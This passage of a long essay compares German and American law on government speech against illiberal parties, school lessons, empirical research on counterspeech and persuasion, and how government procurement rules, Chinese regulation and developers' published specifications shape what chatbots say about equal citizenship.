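Germany's domestic intelligence agencies publish annual reports naming groups they consider extremist. These reports are a direct form of state speech in which the government can criticise a party for its aims. In 1975 the Constitutional Court allowed the interior ministry to describe the NPD as hostile to the constitution, because officials who must defend the constitutional order may give their assessment of its opponents.

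In the 1990s the state of North Rhine-Westphalia listed *Junge Freiheit*, a right-wing weekly, in its reports because it saw indications of extremist aims. The paper could still publish, but in 2005 the Constitutional Court ruled that the listing restricted press freedom because it could frighten off readers, advertisers and contributors, and so worked much like a sanction. The court said that criticising constitutional values does not by itself make a paper a threat to them. The state had to show that the paper was working against the basic order, could not simply attribute guest authors' opinions to the editors, and had to distinguish suspicion from proven extremism. The lower courts had to reconsider the case.

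The American Supreme Court took a very different view of a similar case. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), it allowed the government to classify three Canadian films about acid rain and nuclear war as "political propaganda", although a state senator who wanted to show them feared the label would harm his reputation. The majority thought the term was neutral and said he could explain it to his audience.

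The German approach better fits how such lists work, because an advertiser who sees a newspaper named in an intelligence report will leave before hearing the editor's explanation. Billingham left open whether official condemnation could amount to a symbolic sanction, and *Junge Freiheit* shows that a court can treat it as one without forbidding it. The court instead required evidence in proportion to the harm. Brettschneider could easily add that requirement to his theory, since a state that has to give reasons for equal rights can also be asked to give reasons for calling someone an enemy of those rights.

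### Lessons that children cannot skip

Teachers grade the pupils they speak to, but American law protects pupils from having to agree with them. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that schools may not make pupils salute the flag. Schools still choose what to teach, however, and for a long time parents who disliked the lessons had little success in court.

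*Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987) is the best-known example. Fundamentalist Christian families in Tennessee objected to a series of school readers that included stories about magic, other religions and unconventional roles for boys and girls, and asked the school to excuse their children from reading classes. A federal appeals court refused, holding that the school had exposed the children to ideas without requiring them to believe or affirm any, and that this did not burden their religion. The parents also complained that the books taught tolerance of all religions as equally good. The court answered that schools could teach a *civil* tolerance, under which pupils must live alongside people of other faiths but need not regard those faiths as equal to their own. This is almost exactly the distinction Brettschneider tries to maintain between political and comprehensive values.

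*Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) moved the law in parents' favor. Montgomery County in Maryland had added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its elementary school English lessons. It first let parents withdraw their children from these lessons, then stopped allowing it. Muslim and Christian families sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them six to three. Justice Alito wrote that the books presented same-sex marriage as something to celebrate, and that guidance for teachers suggested how to answer children who disagreed. Given the pupils' age and their teachers' authority, he thought this put real pressure on the religious upbringing the parents wanted. The Court ordered the school board to notify the families in advance and let them opt out while the case continued. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that mere exposure to ideas does not burden religion, and that in a country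 with so many faiths almost any lesson will offend someone's religious beliefs.

The ruling was about books, but in December 2025 the Supreme Court told a lower court to use it in reconsidering whether New York may require Amish schoolchildren to be vaccinated.

Under *Mahmoud*, schools may still teach that gay citizens are equal, but religious families can opt out, and those are often the families whose beliefs such lessons might change. The effect on democratic persuasion depends on how later courts read the ruling. A lesson saying that the law lets two men marry, and that a classmate's fathers deserve the same respect as other parents, would fit the civil tolerance of *Mozert*, but a lesson telling six-year-olds that it is wrong to think otherwise would not. If courts let parents opt out of only the second kind, they would take away little that Brettschneider should want to keep. If they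 extend the right to both, a child could go through school without hearing why her classmates have rights.

The government speech doctrine gives the politicians who control schools a different sort of power. *The Government Speech Doctrine Goes to School* describes how states have defended laws that remove books or restrict what teachers may say about certain subjects by arguing that everything in a school is government speech. The essay calls these "educational suppression laws" and proposes a limit on the doctrine based on preventing distortion. If the states are right, a legislature's authority to add the history of segregation to the curriculum also allows it to remove that history. Student speech leads to disputes too, because schools may restrict some expression that people could mistake for the school's own. In June 2026, CBS News reported, the Supreme Court declined to hear such a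 dispute over a high school club's "Defund Planned Parenthood" posters.

German parents have fewer exits. The state requires children to attend school and hardly ever permits home education, and in 2003 the Constitutional Court accepted as a reason for this the public's interest in preventing "parallel societies" formed around a religion or ideology. Protection for pupils comes mostly from how teachers are expected to teach. In 1976 experts in civic education, who disagreed bitterly about politics, met in the small town of Beutelsbach. The *Beutelsbach Consensus* that came out of the meeting has three principles:

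- Teachers may not overwhelm pupils, meaning that they may not catch them off guard with desirable opinions and so keep them from forming their own judgement.
- Whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics must also appear controversial in class.
- Pupils should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests in it, and to look for ways of influencing it.

The consensus has shaped German civic education ever since, though it is not a statute. Under it, the two education ministries that taught opposite doctrines about affirmative action would both have had to present the question as a dispute. The consensus also fits Fox's demand that pupils come to endorse equal citizenship for themselves.

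The second principle can be abused. A party that wins seats by proposing to take rights away from Muslims can claim that their equality has become controversial and that teachers must present both sides. In 2018 the AfD in Hamburg set up a website where people could report teachers for breaching neutrality. But the consensus does not require teachers to be neutral about the constitution. German school laws commit them to human dignity and democracy, so they may say that the party's proposal violates the Basic Law, as long as pupils who support it can argue back without losing marks. Teachers must still present both sides of questions such as how much immigration to allow, but not of whether a Muslim classmate should have the right to vote.

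### The leaflet in two countries

An American government could send every household a leaflet against a party like the NPD. No court would ask it for reasons or check whether the party really opposed equal citizenship, as long as the leaflet came with no threat and did not amount to electioneering. The government would be equally free to send a leaflet accusing supporters of gay marriage of destroying the family. American law therefore permits nearly everything in Brettschneider's theory but enforces only parts of his means-based limit. His limit on substance therefore depends almost entirely on officials' consciences and on voters.

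A German ministry would have to make its case less directly. It could explain at length, without naming the party, why citizens of every origin have the same rights. If it wanted to name the party, its best option would be to publish evidence of the party's aims in a soberly worded official report. The minister could make further criticisms at a rally paid for by her own party. These limits conflict with Brettschneider's view that the state should condemn openly hostile groups by name, but most of his publicity argument still holds because it does not require a named target.

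Germany's limits on government speech would matter most if the AfD took office. An AfD education minister who used the ministry's website to attack the Greens would be bound by the same rule as Wanka, and the court has already enforced that rule against the AfD's opponents.

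## Does arguing with people change illiberal views?

Even when a German minister may lawfully answer a party like the NPD, doing so may not do any good. Brettschneider hopes that state persuasion will win over some people who hold illiberal views, and that other citizens will learn from hearing it. West predicts defiance, comparing people with illiberal views to teenagers who smoke and drink more after a public health campaign tells them to stop, though she gives no data for the comparison. Billingham thinks the groups the state criticises are at least as likely to feel under attack as to reconsider.

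These predictions concern different outcomes, so several could come true at once. Suppose the chancellor denounces the NPD's programme on television. A supporter might change his *belief* and accept that his Muslim neighbours are his equals. Or he might keep the belief but stop posting it online, which changes only his *expression*. Viewers who never liked the party might revise their idea of the *social norm*, meaning what they think most other Germans believe. The people the party attacks might feel more secure.

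In *Counterspeech*, Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson (2023) argue that researchers have to decide which outcome matters before they can say whether counterspeech works. If someone claims that all Muslims support terrorism, statistics may correct the false belief without reducing the stigma, which depends more on feeling. A joke at the speaker's expense or a show of solidarity might reduce the stigma more. If Waldron is right that hate speech mainly harms people by taking away their assurance, researchers should find out whether counterspeech reassures the people targeted. They more often measure how much hate speech appears afterwards, which is easier but may be a poor guide to how safe those people feel.

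### Does a rebuttal spread the idea it rebuts?

Lepoutre worries that denying an insult makes it more *salient*, or prominent in people's minds. Someone who protests that immigrants are not parasites, for example, still mentions immigrants and parasites together. People tend to believe claims they can process easily, and familiar claims are easy to process. He therefore recommends *positive counterspeech*, which affirms something true without repeating the insult. A minister might say that immigrants help keep hospitals running.

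Fraser (2023), in *How to talk back*, supports counterspeech but doubts this explanation. People who hear that Kampala is the largest city in Uganda do not normally start to wonder whether another city is larger, so it is unclear why denying a stereotype should make people entertain it. She also imagines a man who tells a colleague that women are submissive. The colleague replies sarcastically that his own wife does whatever he tells her. This reply repeats the stereotype, so on Lepoutre's account it should do harm, yet it makes the stereotype look ridiculous.

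Fraser's alternative relies on an idea from the study of language, the *question under discussion*, which is the question, often unspoken, that people in a conversation are trying to answer. When someone asserts that immigrants are parasites, the question becomes whether they are. Someone who flatly denies it gives the right answer but accepts the question, and a group whose standing is secure does not have to hear people debate it. Sarcasm works better because it changes the question to why anyone would believe such a thing. Positive counterspeech helps only partly, because praising immigrants' work in hospitals still invites people to discuss whether immigrants contribute enough. Fraser would instead have a minister talk about how much the country values its hospitals and mention in passing that they depend on immigrants.

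That advice is hard to combine with Brettschneider's theory that the state should give its reasons openly. A leaflet explaining why Muslims have equal rights unavoidably implies that those rights need explaining. This probably matters less when many people are already debating the question. The NPD was too small to get most Germans debating whether their neighbours belonged in the country, but a leaflet to every household might have started that debate. When a large party campaigns on the question, people are already discussing it, and ministers cannot stop them by keeping quiet.

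Lepoutre and Fraser both argue mainly from intuitions about short imaginary conversations, though Lepoutre also cites some experiments on misinformation. In one, people who read a US government health flyer that set myths about vaccines beside the facts became more likely to mistake the myths for facts. In another, the political scientist Adam Berinsky found that correcting a rumour about "death panels" in President Obama's health law made people somewhat more likely to reject it, but most of the effect disappeared within a few weeks. Cepollaro and colleagues point to newer evidence that people often exaggerate the risk of such corrections backfiring. They add that this evidence comes from experiments on fact-checking misinformation, so it does not settle what happens when someone answers hate speech.

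Factual corrections seem to lose their effect over time more often than they backfire. Lepoutre proposes to keep repeating true information and to warn people about unreliable sources before they encounter the falsehood. Fraser sees a danger in these warnings, because if officials teach the public to trust only established news organisations, small outlets that report on problems the powerful overlook may lose the credibility they need.

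### What people learn from official decisions

Court rulings offer some of the best evidence on how people respond when the state takes a side. In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck ran two studies around the decision and published them as *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017).

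Researchers ran the first experiment before the Supreme Court ruled on gay marriage. According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*, they recruited more than 1,600 people to read an article about the case and varied what it said about the likely ruling. Readers who expected a favourable ruling thought other Americans were more supportive of gay marriage, and they expressed more support themselves.

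The second study, in which Tankard and Paluck surveyed the same 1,063 people five times between March and late July 2015, followed the real decision and found something different. As Paluck's research group explained in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, people's own opinions did not shift, but immediately after the ruling they thought far more Americans supported gay marriage. The jump in perceived support was twice as large as the rise in personal support over the previous 15 years, and it occurred among both liberals and conservatives.

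The experiment could isolate the effect of expecting a ruling, but it measured a response to a single article. The survey covered a real event over several weeks, but it had no comparison group because everyone in the country heard about the decision at the same time. People also saw wedding photographs, street celebrations and the White House lit in rainbow colours, any of which might have changed their idea of what others thought.

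A later ruling helps to separate the effect of a decision from the effect of the reaction to it. In 2022, after a draft of the opinion leaked, the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Paluck's group was already following about 3,000 people. After the leak, their own views on abortion stayed the same, but their perception of other people's views again changed, this time against the Court. They thought more Americans supported legal abortion than they had before, and the change was about half as large as the one after *Obergefell*.

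In *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues used a three-wave panel with 5,489 interviews and found the same pattern after the official decision. The ruling changed people's views on whether the constitution protects abortion and sharply divided Republicans and Democrats in their opinions of the Court, but it did not directly change people's personal opinions about abortion. Clark and colleagues argue that wide coverage of opposition to the ruling made support for abortion rights look more common.

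This is mixed news for democratic persuasion. Brettschneider wants the Court to teach citizens why they have rights, but there is little sign here that its rulings changed what people thought about marriage or abortion. People did learn something about one another's views, which matters if the aim is to reassure those whom others despise. A gay couple may feel safer holding hands in a town where everyone believes that most people approve. But the state cannot fully control what people infer about others' views. If a minister's attack on the AfD brought large crowds onto the streets to defend the party, viewers might conclude that its views were more popular than they had supposed.

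Attitudes may also change too slowly for a five-month survey to detect. Ofosu and colleagues compared trends in anti-gay bias across American states that legalised same-sex marriage at different times, beginning with Massachusetts in 2004. According to the McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*, bias fell more sharply in states that had passed legislation locally. Inverse reports that in the 15 states that had not legalised it before the Supreme Court did so nationwide, bias had also been falling but rose after the ruling. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, said their data could not explain the backlash. He suspected that people saw the ruling as a threat to their values, and that the effect had since levelled off or reversed.

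The backlash, which occurred where outsiders had imposed the change, is close to what West and Billingham predict. But states probably legalised same-sex marriage when and where opinion was already moving, so some of the faster decline might have happened without the new laws. *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a review that covers 16 studies of wider social effects, is consistent with the more hopeful half of Ofosu's findings. It reports that legalisation was generally associated with greater public support for sexual minorities' rights.

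Evidence on reassurance itself is rarer. Huang and Liang (2022), in *Effects of Same-Sex Marriage Legalization for Sexual Minority Men in Taiwan*, surveyed 731 gay and 132 bisexual men when Taiwan legalised same-sex marriage in May 2019, and again in October 2020. By the second survey the men reported fewer symptoms of depression and less stress from how others treated them, and more of them had come out to friends and family. Single men improved about as much as men with partners, which suggests that they gained something besides the chance to marry, perhaps public recognition. Without a comparison group, however, Huang and Liang could not rule out the effects of other changes over those 17 months. The men were also responding to a new legal right, and a speech that left the law unchanged might have comforted them much less.

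### Telling people not to be prejudiced

The most direct support for West's prediction of defiance comes from two experiments in Toronto, reported in *Ironic Effects of Antiprejudice Messages* (Legault, Gutsell and Inzlicht 2011). The psychologists gave 103 non-Black undergraduates material presented as part of a new campus initiative. One group read a brochure that stressed the students' freedom to choose and explained why overcoming prejudice was worthwhile. Another read a brochure that urged them to combat prejudice and comply with social norms against it. A third read only a definition of prejudice. All the students then answered a standard questionnaire about attitudes to Black people.

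Students who had read the brochure about choice showed less prejudice than those who had read only the definition, and those who had read the brochure about compliance showed more. A second experiment with 109 students used a subtler method. Some students agreed with statements such as "I can freely decide to be a nonprejudiced person" and wrote about why being unprejudiced was satisfying. Others agreed with statements about guilt and social disapproval and wrote about their sense of obligation. The average prejudice scores were 3.71 in the first group, 4.43 in the second and 4.04 in a group that did neither. The three groups ranked in the same order on a test of automatic associations between race and positive or negative words.

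Legault and colleagues concluded that pressure can be worse than doing nothing, and they criticised real campaigns, including the Canadian government's "Racism. Stop it!", which they did not test. Their experiments are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Each group had only about 35 students, and the researchers measured prejudice in the same session, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted even a day. In the first experiment, the difference between the compliance brochure and the definition was barely statistically significant. Students given the compliance brochure also had almost the same reasons for avoiding prejudice as those given the definition, so a change in those reasons cannot explain why their prejudice rose. Legault and colleagues suggest that the students were rebelling against the pressure.

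The experiments still raise a difficulty for Brettschneider. He says the state should persuade with reasons, as the first brochure did. But he also says citizens have a duty to revise their illiberal beliefs, and "People should be unprejudiced" was among the statements that went with higher prejudice. If the Toronto results hold up in larger studies, a minister would do better to explain why equality is worth having than to remind people that they owe it to one another, even if they do owe it.

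### Politicians who defend democracy

In *Making the case for democracy*, the political scientists Wuttke and Foos (2024) took the name of Brettschneider's theory and tested a version of it. They arranged 16 online town hall meetings between German citizens and members of the federal and state parliaments during the second wave of Covid-19. Eight legislators from five parties each held two one-hour meetings. Wuttke and Foos left out the AfD, partly because they feared its politicians would spread misinformation about vaccines.

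In one of the two meetings, which the researchers picked at random, the legislator discussed the pandemic as usual. In the other, a political scientist first spoke for about five minutes on democracy during Covid-19, and the legislator kept returning to the subject while answering questions. One politician from a governing party began by saying that many people thought Germany had become a dictatorship, and disagreed with them. The same politician conceded that the government should stop acting by decree and said that no party had a monopoly on the truth.

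People who attended these meetings were afterwards 0.35 points more satisfied with democracy, on a five-point scale, than people who attended the ordinary ones. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread, gives an effect of 0.36, which can be compared with results from other scales. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the democracy meetings had about a 60% chance of being more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the ordinary ones, where 50% would mean no effect. Wuttke and Foos calculate that one in seven dissatisfied citizens became satisfied.

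The result is less secure than it appears from those figures. Of 529 people who registered, only 183 took part and completed the survey, far fewer than planned, and university graduates were over-represented. Wuttke and Foos had committed in advance to four main measures and to an analysis that adjusted for participants' backgrounds and earlier opinions. In that analysis, none of the four reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, even with a lenient test for improvement only. Satisfaction came closest, at 7%. Participants also seemed somewhat less worried about their democratic rights and somewhat more willing to accept compromise between competing interests. They were no more likely to sign petitions defending democracy or subscribe to a newsletter about it. A month later, only the greater acceptance of competing interests was still visible.

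The meetings offer a small reason to doubt that open rebuttal backfires. In the talk, the political scientist argued against the claim that Germany was no longer a proper democracy, which is the kind of denial that worries Lepoutre and Fraser. If the denial had spread the claim, concern about democratic rights should have risen, but the estimates suggest it fell. However, someone who doubts that lockdowns are democratic is very different from someone who wants to deport Muslim citizens. Wuttke and Foos sought "wavering democrats" and excluded the six applicants whose answers marked them as militant opponents of democracy. They did not ask whether anyone's view of minorities had changed.

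In a more heated setting, speeches by politicians had no detectable effect on viewers' commitment to democratic norms. *Null Effects of Pro-Democracy Speeches by U.S. Republicans* (Wuttke, Sichart and Foos, 2023) tested speeches that Arnold Schwarzenegger and Mitch McConnell gave after rioters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. Both men might have seemed ideal messengers because they were prominent Republicans and many Republican voters sided with Donald Trump. Wuttke and colleagues contrast this emergency with calmer, more deliberative occasions like the German meetings. The formats also differed, since viewers of a recorded speech cannot question the speaker or hear him concede that a complaint is partly right.

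### Arguments, stories and time

Few experiments on reducing prejudice tell a government much about lasting change. In *Prejudice Reduction*, Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2020) reviewed 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019. Three-quarters tested "light touch" methods, such as a short exercise in imagining another person's point of view. The long-term effects of these methods remain unclear. The reviewers also found signs of publication bias, which occurs when journals publish successful experiments more often than failed ones. This bias makes the average published effect look larger than the true one.

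Experiments outside the laboratory give a more encouraging average. *What reduces prejudice in the real world?* combined 34 tests in community settings, with 7,522 participants, and estimated an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations (plausible range 0.19 to 0.56). That is about the same as the effect of the German town halls on satisfaction with democracy. But the economist Lowe (2025), in *Has intergroup contact delivered*, finds it remarkable that the evidence for real-world methods is still so weak after decades of demand for them.

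Work on *deep canvassing* stands out because the researchers checked for effects months later. Canvassers talk to voters on their doorsteps for about ten minutes, listen without judging and encourage them to think about a time when somebody treated them as different. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested the method in Miami and published the results in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). They randomly assigned 501 voters to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. Those who talked about transgender people were less prejudiced afterwards than the recycling group, and the difference lasted at least three months.

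In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman tested which part of a canvassing conversation changes voters' attitudes. Across three experiments, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first experiment, arguments alone had no effect on voters' attitudes. When canvassers used the same arguments and also exchanged personal stories with voters, attitudes became less exclusionary and stayed that way for at least four months.

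The lasting effect was tiny, at 0.08 standard deviations. By the calculation used for the town halls, a voter who had exchanged stories had about a 52% chance of holding more inclusive attitudes than one who had not. A campaign that reached a million people could still shift many of them, but it would need a lot of canvassers.

The more troubling result for Brettschneider is that arguments alone had no measurable effect in these doorstep conversations, because his state relies on explaining why citizens have equal rights. He can reply that the stories also gave people reasons, by showing them what exclusion is like, as a survivor's testimony does in a museum. That reply seems fair, but it leaves officials with a practical problem, because a ministry has no personal story to tell, as a canvasser does when she talks about her own brother who lacks papers. The ministry could pay for training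 and let volunteers hold the conversations, but then the voter would be hearing from a neighbour and not from the state.

It may be easier to change what people post online than what they think. In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (2021), Dominik Hangartner and colleagues studied 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. The researchers replied to some with an appeal to empathy for the people attacked, to others with a warning about the consequences of such posts, and to others with a joke. The rest received no reply.

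The appeals to empathy led users to delete more of their old xenophobic posts and to write somewhat fewer new ones over the next four weeks, a drop of about 0.1 standard deviations. Jokes and warnings made no consistent difference, which counts a little against Fraser's hopes for ridicule, at least as a way to influence the speaker. But she mainly wants to protect the people under attack, and a joke might do that even if the racist keeps posting. We can't tell from deleted posts whether their writers felt remorse or embarrassment, though this may not matter much to people who would otherwise have read them.

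### What chatbots can change

AI systems can talk with people when there are too few canvassers to do it. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, became the model for this research. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in and their evidence for it, then had a chatbot answer that evidence point by point. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

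*LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on how large language models (the systems behind chatbots) handle politics, reports that such conversations can also reduce false beliefs about stolen elections. It adds that there is early evidence that talking to chatbots may deepen political polarisation but lower hostility.

In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Tailoring the message to the individual made less difference than many people had feared. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and instructing it how to argue raised the effect by up to 27%. Both methods worked largely by getting the models to make more factual claims in each conversation.

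Many of those claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of them and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A government that chose a system only for its persuasiveness would therefore be likely to misinform its citizens, which would break Brettschneider's rule that state rhetoric must be truthful. However, according to *LLM Civic Discourse*, researchers have found that training models to be truthful can give them a left-leaning bias, which would make it harder to convince conservatives that the system was fair.

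These trials, in which facts changed people's views, seem to conflict with the doorstep experiments, in which arguments failed. The results may differ because the researchers were trying to change different kinds of attitude. Someone who thinks an election was stolen usually has evidence in mind, and a well-informed opponent can rebut it. Dislike of immigrants may rest on no particular claim, as West says of much hate speech. The results may also differ because chatbots can answer whatever evidence a person brings up, while a canvasser has a limited stock of arguments. The experiments differed in too many ways for a comparison between them to separate these explanations.

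If the first explanation is right, factual argument should work best on illiberal views that depend on a falsehood. A man who wants to exclude Jews from public office because he believes they secretly control the banks might change his mind once he stops believing that, or he might look for another reason to exclude them. To find out, researchers have to ask people whether Jews should be allowed to hold office, as well as whether they believe the conspiracy theory. They would also need to keep repeating the trials, because the models that Costello and Hackenburg tested are much less capable than those people use in late 2026.

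### When the state is the speaker

Most of this evidence concerns speakers other than the state, such as canvassers, strangers on Twitter and researchers' chatbots. The Toronto brochures appeared to come from a university, and the German legislators spoke as individual politicians, half of them from opposition parties. Only the marriage and abortion studies concern official acts, and in those cases the state changed people's legal rights at the same time as it sent a message. None of these experiments presented people who deny others' equality with an argument for equal citizenship signed by their government.

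Coming from the state could make a message more or less effective. The state has more authority than a private citizen to reassure a minority, but Cepollaro and colleagues suspect that nobody has authority with everyone in a very divided society. The same message from the state might therefore reassure a Muslim family and anger an NPD voter, in which case Brettschneider and West would both be right.

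Researchers could test this by randomly assigning households to receive the leaflet under the federal government's name, the same leaflet under a charity's name, or nothing. Several months later, they could ask people what they believed about equal rights and what they thought their neighbours believed. They would need to include enough committed opponents of equality to see whether the government's name hardened their views, and enough members of minorities to see whether it made them feel safer. If the government's leaflet reassured minorities, it would serve one of the better reasons for sending it, even if it changed nobody's mind. If it also made hostile neighbours more hostile, officials would have to weigh that reassurance against the greater risk to those minorities.

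## Who decides what AI systems say about illiberal views?

A German voter who throws away the government's leaflet may still ask a chatbot whether Muslims should have the same rights as he does. The answer depends on how people selected the system's training data, rated its draft answers and wrote its instructions. Those people may work for a government or for a company, which may sell to a government, obey one or make its own rules.

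### A government's own chatbot

Britain's GOV.UK Chat answers questions on behalf of the state. In May, the Government Digital Service announced that everyone with the government's app would get access to it (*Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). In the weeks after a quiet first release, it had more than 7,800 users and received more than 15,000 questions (Government Digital Service, 2026). Testers had found it most helpful on subjects like childcare support, buying a first home and the State Pension.

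Anthropic supplies the language model for GOV.UK Chat, but the government restricts what the model can draw on. According to *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the system from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), software first searches about 100,000 GOV.UK pages for passages close in meaning to the question. The model then writes an answer from those passages, with links, and is instructed to ignore what it learned in training. A further model call checks the draft before the user sees it. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a page of technical documentation, says this check should catch "political rhetoric", personal data and advice on anything illegal, among other things.

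The resulting chatbot explains the law but does not argue for it. If someone asks whether a landlord may turn away a Muslim tenant, it can explain discrimination law if a GOV.UK page covers it. If they ask whether Muslims deserve equal rights, it will probably treat the question as outside its scope. Brettschneider would find this too timid, because it tells citizens what their rights are without explaining why they have them. But this restriction also makes abuse harder, since a minister who wanted different answers about discrimination would normally have to publish different guidance, which anyone could read.

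The exact wording of the checks is in a private repository. There may be a good reason for that, because people who know the wording can look for ways around it. But citizens cannot tell whether a plain statement that everyone has an equal right to vote would count as political rhetoric. The government could publish a definition of political rhetoric without publishing the instructions.

### A government as customer

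The US government influences private chatbots through what it buys. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order issued in July, requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires models to be truthful about facts and to admit uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* forbids them from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them.

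One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. That is a factual error, which people can object to without a theory of neutrality. But the order's definition of DEI includes both discrimination by race or sex and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. On Brettschneider's theory, defending discrimination is illiberal. But whether institutions disadvantage Black people without anyone intending it is a question about how society works, and neither answer denies anyone's equality. By treating one answer as dogma, the order takes a side in a dispute he would leave to citizens.

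The order does not specify whether a model may tell an NPD voter that he is wrong about Muslims. Officials might disagree over whether that is an ideological judgement or a statement of constitutional principle. A company could try to protect itself by disclosing its ideological judgements, which the order lets vendors do by publishing specifications, test results or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question). This resembles Greene's condition that a state must reveal itself as the speaker when it persuades.

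The Office of Management and Budget's implementing guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. When the public will use the system, agencies may ask for more, including system prompts, tests for political bias and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

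Agencies have since been turning the guidance into contract terms. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages many federal contracts, drafted a clause asking contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the June draft dropped this qualification and would require contractors to "ensure" that their models were unbiased. The draft would also let the government test models without warning, against benchmarks it would reveal only if it penalised the contractor for bias. Contractors facing such tests could share Billingham's worry about unpredictable censure.

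GSA issued its clause at the start of October without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause was due to take effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). On 20 October, the Pentagon reminded its own buyers that they had to comply with the White House's directives and gave them template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

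The order says that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately. But it concerns how companies develop their models, and a company may find it cheaper to change one model for everybody than to build a separate one for the government. The FTC, the consumer protection agency, has proposed going further. Under its draft policy statement, open for comment until 31 July 2026, a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims. The FTC also said that Colorado's AI law appeared to coerce companies into advancing the state's ideology. Colorado could accuse the FTC of the same thing, much as the two imagined education ministries denounced each other over affirmative action.

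In its reply to the FTC, the digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that nobody can finish training a useful AI system without making value choices, because people have to decide which answers are better. A regulator needs an undistorted answer for comparison before it can call another answer distorted. Finding one is possible when the question is who won an election, but much harder when the question is whether a law is fair.

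### Official values by law

China requires every chatbot offered to the public on the mainland to uphold the "core socialist values", whoever builds it and whether or not the government is a customer. The requirement is in China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. The twelve official values include freedom, equality, patriotism and harmony. The measures ban content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. They also ban content that promotes ethnic hatred or discrimination, so a Chinese chatbot ought to reject the NPD's programme.

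A technical standard of February 2024 turned these rules into tests. Developers had to keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, which included questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A company therefore had to train its chatbot to discuss these subjects acceptably, because a chatbot that avoided politics altogether would fail.

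On paper, the Chinese rules oppose some of the same views as Brettschneider does, but they also restrict what else users may read and say. A chatbot can tell a user in Xinjiang that all ethnic groups are equal, but it will probably not help her argue that the government treats Uyghurs as less than equal. That makes it much harder to expose the kind of hypocritical state West describes.

### Rules written by the developers

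Elsewhere, the companies that build chatbots mostly set the values themselves. Anthropic explains what it wants from its Claude models in a constitution, and published a new version in January 2026. OpenAI has revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, several times since the first draft in May 2024.

Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on all sides of political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and keep its opinions on the most divisive issues to itself. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if the answer is unwelcome.

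Under the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, a model should take an objective point of view and describe each significant position in terms its supporters would accept. It should take no stance on most ethical questions, but should say that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules apply differently to illiberal views. OpenAI's exception covers a proposal to take the vote away from Muslims, because voting is a human right, but probably not opposition to gay marriage. This is close to the thin version of equal citizenship that Billingham prefers. Anthropic includes equal and fair treatment of individuals among the values Claude should weigh, but its rule on reticence depends on who counts as reasonable. A segregationist is unreasonable in Rawls's technical sense, but in the everyday sense he might count as a reasonable person with different values. Claude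 would then have to treat his view as one side of a debate. The rest of the constitution strongly supports using Rawls's sense, but does not state this explicitly.

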